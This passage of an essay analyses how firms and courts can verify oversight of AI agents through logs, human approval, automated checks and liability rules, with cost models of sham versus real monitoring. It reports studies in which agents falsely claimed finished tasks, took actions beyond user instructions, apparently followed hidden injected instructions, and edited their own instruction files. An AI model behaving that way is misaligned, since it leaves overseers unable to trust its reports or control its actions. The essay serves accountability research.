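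Logs can also help a firm explain why its agent behaved well. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that only an agent's logs show how it achieved a result, since test scores show just the result. For example, an agent might give an investor the right figure because a filter blocked the wrong one, or by luck.

Experts can test an agent's controls by having a copy of the agent answer the same simulated hesitant investor a thousand times, then repeating the test with the controls switched off. If the share of false answers is the same, the controls made no difference in that situation. To test staff training this way, a firm would have to train some offices and not others, then compare a year of complaints from each group.

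*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on five Claude models. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no software could do both. Teams of nine agents, a manager and eight coders, built software that missed more cases than a single agent's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the difference was 59 percentage points.

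The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. A Claude model then read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Agents in teams mostly did their own part and left the rest to others.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. A safety document that the manager wrote and shared with the coders raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points on average. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, raised it by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The safety lead made it more likely that somebody looked for the problem. The document did not make the agents test the system more often, but it seems to have made them more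 cautious. A written policy may therefore do more for AI agents than for staff who never open it, if the firm puts it in the agents' instructions.

This is much better evidence than the older studies of company ethics programmes provide, because the researchers could change one control at a time. But the results cover only Claude models and varied by task. When the teams built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm that has tested one agent therefore cannot assume that a team of the same agents will behave as well, and a court should ask whether the firm tested a single agent or the team.

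Technical limits, such as a filter that blocks unapproved figures, are the easiest controls to inspect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents software that traces where an agent's files came from and blocks steps that would break the user's instructions. It detected 89% of 120 prohibited steps, and for one agent it cut the share of harmful actions that went through from 43% to 5%.

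Blycha and colleagues point out that the limits a firm writes for itself determine what an agent can reach, but not under whose authority it acts. An inspector might confirm that the investor agent could quote only approved returns and still not know who had approved its sales pitch. Blycha and colleagues also mention a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, partly over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, so the case may show how well a court can judge technical controls.

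### What a log leaves out

An agent's log can look complete and seem to support a false claim about oversight. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address, and the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm. But the firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the document, and the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one, so the firm's claim is false.

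Zhao proposes that a firm should specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. It matters who writes the records because a digital signature can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that every action was recorded. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write. For the investor messages, this could be the mail server's list of everything it delivered.

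An agent's summary of its work is a poor substitute for the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The reports mentioned roughly one in eleven of the approximately 356,000 logged actions, and they were no more complete in sessions that needed no human correction. Some omissions are sensible, since nobody wants a list of every file the agent opened, but summaries can also be false. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reported several cases from a two-week live test in which agents said they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A compliance file full of such reports would be paper compliance, and the firm could produce it without any employee writing it.

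The full log, by contrast, is too long for anyone to read. Those coding sessions averaged more than 60 actions each, and a sales agent might hold a million conversations a year. Another AI model can read the logs, but it may draw conclusions they don't support. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models to work out which records an agent in a simulated bank had cited for details such as a payee's account number. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table the researchers had left out, which linked the agent's citations to particular records. One model still named a source in 26 of those cases and was right in 22, which would make its guessing harder for a court to notice. Unsupported answers became less common when the researchers supplied the table, so a firm should save such links along with the messages.

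A deployer can keep only the records that the product lets it make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging system and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The logging requirement would probably not cover an agent that sells investments.

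### People who approve almost everything

Many firms will offer human approval as their main evidence of oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 hired testers used the company's coding tool, which asked for permission before running commands. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

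Anthropic sells the tool and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But studies by researchers without that interest also found weak review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Fewer than half said they read permission requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking.

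*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven, though some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. People who wrote standing rules in advance allowed 60%. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed.

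Better information helps reviewers, though it takes them longer to read. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers requests like this one. A user has told an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor, and nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

| What the reviewer saw | Prohibited actions approved | Median time per decision |
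|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers let through about a quarter of the prohibited actions. At 33 seconds each, a reviewer could make about 110 decisions an hour. A reviewer who approves 300 messages an hour spends 12 seconds on each, less than the volunteers spent on a short description, and that pace would be visible in the log.

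Other signs of activity are weaker evidence of oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked code from an AI agent, some of which contained faults that the automatic tests did not catch. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Those who fixed a fault spent nearly twice as long on the task but did not type faster or move the mouse more. They spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A firm that judged its reviewers by their typing or mouse activity could therefore reward those who miss faults.

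Two more studies suggest that firms cannot solve the problem just by giving reviewers more to look at. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely watch their agents' logs and rely instead on indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. A new display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but not noticeably more accurate.

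Records of approval are therefore weak evidence, but a firm can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by planting false messages and counting how many they catch. The share caught would give a court evidence that doesn't depend on how well the firm writes policies. The tests might also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. In the programming study, people caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when correct code came in between.

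A court that treats a human signature as proof of proper care could credit human review even where an automated check is the stronger control. Automated checks can also be flawed, because the same company may supply both the agent and the check. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

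### When the agent has changed before the trial

A serious fraud case can take years to reach court, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model. The expert can then test only a newer model, which may lie more or less often than the old one. Zhao would have firms record which version of the model, its tools and its controls was running at the time. Those records would show which version the expert should test, but they would not make the old model available.

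An incident may not recur when it is tested again, even with the same model. Yun and colleagues examined one case in which hidden instructions had apparently led an agent to take an unauthorised action. They reran it twice under the original conditions, and the agent behaved properly both times. One case is weak evidence, but agents do vary from run to run. If the investor agent lied in one conversation in 10,000, an expert who ran 100 conversations would probably see no lies. That result would not show prosecutors that the complaint was false or show the firm that its controls worked.

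The deployer may also lose control of its own oversight. In August 2026 Anthropic switched new sessions on several of its plans from human approval to the automated check, except for users who had fixed their own setting. Larger business customers had more time to decide, but a small firm that had promised in its policy that a person approved every command could have broken that promise without changing anything. DeBardeleben describes a more abrupt change, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. A firm that depended on one of them would have had to switch quickly to a model it had not tested.

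Agents can sometimes change their own instructions too. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, they could edit the files where those instructions were stored. A firm would need a copy of those files from the day of the false statement, not just the version it wrote at launch.

When nobody can repeat a firm's tests, honest firms relying on a due-diligence defence suffer most. Good logs make it harder for a sham oversight programme to pass, but if the tested model no longer exists, a court is more likely to reject a real one.

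### Adding a sham to the comparison

The main example shows how much these two mistakes matter. In it, monitoring costs £150,000, cuts the number of £100,000 wrongs from five a year to three, and raises the share discovered from a fifth to a half. Suppose a firm can instead spend £20,000 on a sham programme that neither prevents nor exposes any wrongs. This is twice the price of the policies and certificates in earlier examples because it also pays for reviewers who approve whatever they see. The example also assumes that the law treats the agent's false statements as the company's offence, which English criminal law often would not.

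Let *s* be the chance that a court sees through the sham. Under a full defence with a £500,000 fine, the firm with the sham expects one wrong to come to light, so it expects to pay £20,000 + £500,000 × *s*. A firm with real monitoring pays only the £150,000 if courts always accept its defence. Real monitoring is therefore cheaper when *s* is above £130,000 ÷ £500,000, or 26%.

If courts also reject a fifth of real programmes, the monitoring firm has to pay some fines. It expects 1.5 wrongs to come to light, so its expected fines are £150,000 (1.5 × £500,000 × 1/5) and its total cost is £300,000. Courts must then detect the sham in more than 56% of cases (£280,000 ÷ £500,000).

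Under mixed liability with fines of £200,000 and £500,000, the monitoring firm pays £150,000 + 1.5 × £200,000, or £450,000. The firm with the sham pays £220,000 if the court believes it and £300,000 more if it doesn't, so monitoring is cheaper only if *s*, the chance that the court doesn't believe the firm, is above £230,000 ÷ £300,000, or about 77%. If the higher fine is £1 million, the firm with the sham pays £800,000 more when the court doesn't believe it, and the threshold falls to £230,000 ÷ £800,000, or about 29%.

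| Design | No oversight | Sham programme | Real monitoring | Monitoring beats the sham if courts see through it more than | The same, if courts also reject a fifth of real programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability through senior managers | £0 | £20,000 | £150,000 | Never | Never |
| Strict liability, £500,000 fine | £500,000 | £520,000 | £900,000 | Never | Never |
| Failure to prevent, £500,000 fine | £500,000 | £20,000 to £520,000 | £150,000 | 26% | 56% |
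| Mixed liability, £200,000 and £500,000 fines | £500,000 | £220,000 to £520,000 | £450,000 | 77% | Never |
| Mixed liability, £200,000 and £1 million fines | £1 million | £220,000 to £1.02 million | £450,000 | 29% | 59% |

The table's costs for real monitoring assume that courts accept it. Under the first two designs, courts do not judge the monitoring programme, so a firm gets no credit for a sham, but neither design gives the firm a reason to monitor. Strict liability may still be enough for wrongs that a filter can block.

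Court errors can easily undermine the mixed scheme with the £500,000 fine. If courts reject a fifth of real programmes, the monitoring firm pays £540,000, more than it would pay for doing nothing. Raising the higher fine to £1 million makes the scheme about as tolerant of such errors as the full defence, but a careful firm that a court misjudges would then pay £1 million for each wrong discovered.

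### Which assumptions matter most

No one has a good estimate of how often courts would make either mistake about AI agents, so the next table shows what else moves the thresholds. It changes one assumption at a time and supposes that courts always accept real monitoring.

| Assumption | Failure to prevent | Mixed, £500,000 higher fine | Mixed, £1 million higher fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 26% | 77% | 29% |
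| Real monitoring costs £50,000 | 6% | 43% | 16% |
| Prosecutors pursue only half of discovered wrongs | 52% | Monitoring never pays | 45% |
| Half of all wrongs come to light whatever the firm does | 10% | Always pays | Always pays |

Cheaper monitoring helps every scheme because a firm then saves less by faking it. This may be the most realistic way in which AI makes real monitoring more attractive than a sham, since an automated check can review every message at a small cost. Weak enforcement makes every scheme less effective. If prosecutors were as inactive as they have been over tax evasion, monitoring would not be worth its cost to firms under any of these schemes, however well courts could tell real monitoring from a sham.

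The last row matters most. Suppose the law required every deployer to send its agent's log to an independent body that searched it for false statements, and that half of all wrongs were then detected, even at a firm with a sham monitoring programme. That firm would expect to pay for 2.5 wrongs instead of one. Under mixed liability it would pay at least £520,000, more than the £450,000 cost of real monitoring, even if the court accepted its programme as genuine.

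Strict liability would change even more. Because half of all wrongs would be discovered anyway, the fine could fall to £200,000 and still cover the harm. A firm would pay £500,000 with no oversight, £520,000 with sham oversight and £450,000 with monitoring, and no court would have to judge its oversight programme. But a firm that found a false statement would still save money by keeping quiet, because it would expect to pay £100,000 instead of £200,000. The independent body would also need enough staff and computing power to search the logs, and a way to protect customers' private conversations.

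All these figures assume that real monitoring prevents two wrongs out of five, but the studies of human approval give reason to doubt this for some firms. If a firm's reviewers prevented only one, it would pay £100,000 more under mixed liability and would have a reason to replace them with something better. Under a full defence, it would pay nothing extra as long as the court accepted its reviewers as real monitoring. It would have little financial reason to find out whether they caught 14% of false messages or 89%, unless the court asked how many planted false messages they had caught in a test.
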